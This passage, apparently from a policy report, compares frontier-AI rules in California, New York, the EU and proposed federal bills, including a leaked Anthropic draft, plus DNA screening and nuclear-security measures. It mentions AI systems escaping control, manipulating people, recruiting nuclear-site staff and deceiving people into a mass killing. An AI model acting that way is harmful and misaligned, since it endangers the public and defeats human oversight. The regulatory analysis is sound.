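Only California's attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the Act classifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading companies, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

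### New York's law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law, with a few important differences. Like California's law, the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

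New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make further rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk notes that a new office in the department will share enforcement with the attorney general. A regulator with its own staff could respond to new dangers without waiting for legislators, which California's system does not allow.

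Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so both laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

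### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is broader. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. The code names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess each one before release and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

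The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". This would include an AI system that misled a head of state during a nuclear crisis, but might not include one that deceived a single courier.

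Under its legal framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet from manipulation. Developers have a legal duty to assess manipulation, but a developer's method for doing so may be much weaker than the one it uses for biological weapons.

Since February 2025, a separate part of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Harm to one person can be enough. The term "purposefully" is difficult to apply to a chatbot that encourages a violent user, because the chatbot may only be following a general tendency to agree.

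### Government testing

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons, and can draw on government specialists whom a company could not easily hire. For nuclear weapons, the relevant American specialists work at NNSA and its laboratories.

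Neither institute began with legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so both relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. A company has good reason to agree, since it learns about its model's faults, but a developer that expects bad results can decline. Voluntary testing is therefore likely to reveal most about the companies that already cooperate.

### The bills before Congress

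The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none was on the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking consensus and the president as opposed to regulation.

The main safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as waiting in a House committee. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's but adds cyber weapons. It also drops the requirement that help be "expert-level", so the help need only be unavailable to the public.

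Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives, or $10 billion at $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use, so the model would pass. The example is hypothetical, and regulators could set stricter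 minimum requirements for frameworks, but whether a model passes depends heavily on estimates that nobody can make reliably.

The House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also let regulators raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods made a smaller model just as dangerous, Congress would have to act before the law could cover it.

#### Anthropic's draft

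In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the bill with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
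|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | Verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, with a right of appeal | A federal court, if the department proves its case |
| Dangers that allow a block | CBRN or cyber weapons, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
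| Can regulators set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Critics, including Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, expect self-certified evaluators to compete by offering companies the cheapest and easiest checks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it available. He also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

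The list of dangers, as Stanciuc reports it, does not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the reported list is complete, the government could not use this power against a model that helped someone build a nuclear weapon, unless the model had also escaped control or carried out a cyberattack.

One argument for involving a court is that Anthropic, after its dispute with the Pentagon, has reason to fear that officials might misuse a power to ban models. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. But a court could protect companies from abuse without having to ignore the danger to the public.

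Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

Both bills limit the power to block a model to imminent risks. That limit suits cyberattacks, which can happen within minutes, better than it suits help with building weapons. Someone making a biological weapon might need months of advice, and no single answer would look like an emergency. By the time the danger was clearly imminent, the person might no longer need the model.

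After the November elections, Smith (2026) judged in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a federal standard had become possible but that differing state laws would remain for now.

### Controls on materials and suppliers

Laws that don't regulate AI can also make weapons harder to build, for example by requiring DNA screening. Many companies make DNA to order, and some check whether a requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A careful supplier can stop an order whether the customer got advice from ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a textbook.

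Much of this screening is voluntary. An American framework issued in 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded customers. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025. Screening costs money and annoys honest customers, so suppliers that skip it can undercut those that don't. This is a strong argument for requiring all suppliers to screen.

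To illustrate with invented figures, if half of would-be attackers used open-weight models, a perfect filter on every closed model would still miss that half. If all the attackers had to order DNA, screening that caught 80% of dangerous orders would stop more attackers, whichever model they used. Some attackers might not need to order DNA, so screening supplements model safeguards rather than replacing them.

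Treaty law guards against nuclear weapons development partly by protecting nuclear material. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, with an amendment in force since 2016, requires its members to guard civilian nuclear material and facilities and to criminalize theft and sabotage. Each government sets the details, and no international inspectorate checks the security measures.

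Lackner and Kara expect nuclear sites to have most of the responsibility for guarding against AI-assisted attacks, partly because the sites differ too much for AI companies to block every kind of help an attacker might seek. They want security plans to consider physical and computer security together, and they want regulators to keep revising those plans as AI improves instead of relying on a fixed checklist. They also recommend stricter checks on suppliers, since AI could help an impostor pass as a trusted one, and training to prepare staff for chatbots that try to recruit them.

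That training matters because few other measures address the manipulation of a particular person. It lets an employer protect a guard even from someone using an open-weight model, whom a filter on a closed model cannot stop.

### Weapons help and manipulation compared

Existing rules reach a model that helps with weapons more clearly than one that manipulates a person.

| Rule | A model that gave weapons help | A model that manipulated a person |
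|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 | Indirectly, through governments' duties | Only if the manipulation served a banned weapons effort |
| Export controls and nuclear secrecy | Possibly, if the answer contained controlled information | Generally no |
| California's Act | Yes, if the help was expert-level and the possible harm large enough | Only in narrow cases |
| New York's Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
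| EU AI Act and code | Yes, as a systemic risk | Yes, as a systemic risk in some cases and under the ban on harmful techniques |

The laws that apply usually require the developer to assess a risk and report on it. None of the American laws here simply orders a company to make its model refuse to help with weapons.

California's narrow cases could include an AI agent that deceived people into taking part in a mass killing that no human had requested. The Act's test is whether the conduct would be murder if a human had done it, so it avoids the problem that software cannot have a guilty mind. A human who uses an innocent person to kill can be guilty of murder, so an AI system that did the same would seem to qualify. But this part of the definition would not apply if a human plotter closely supervised the system.

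The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also excludes nearly all known cases of violence blamed on a chatbot. The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the Gavalas case both fall below it, so the people suing over them have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. The FRONTIER Act would override the California statute but preserve such general laws, so a company could still be sued over the manipulation of a single person.
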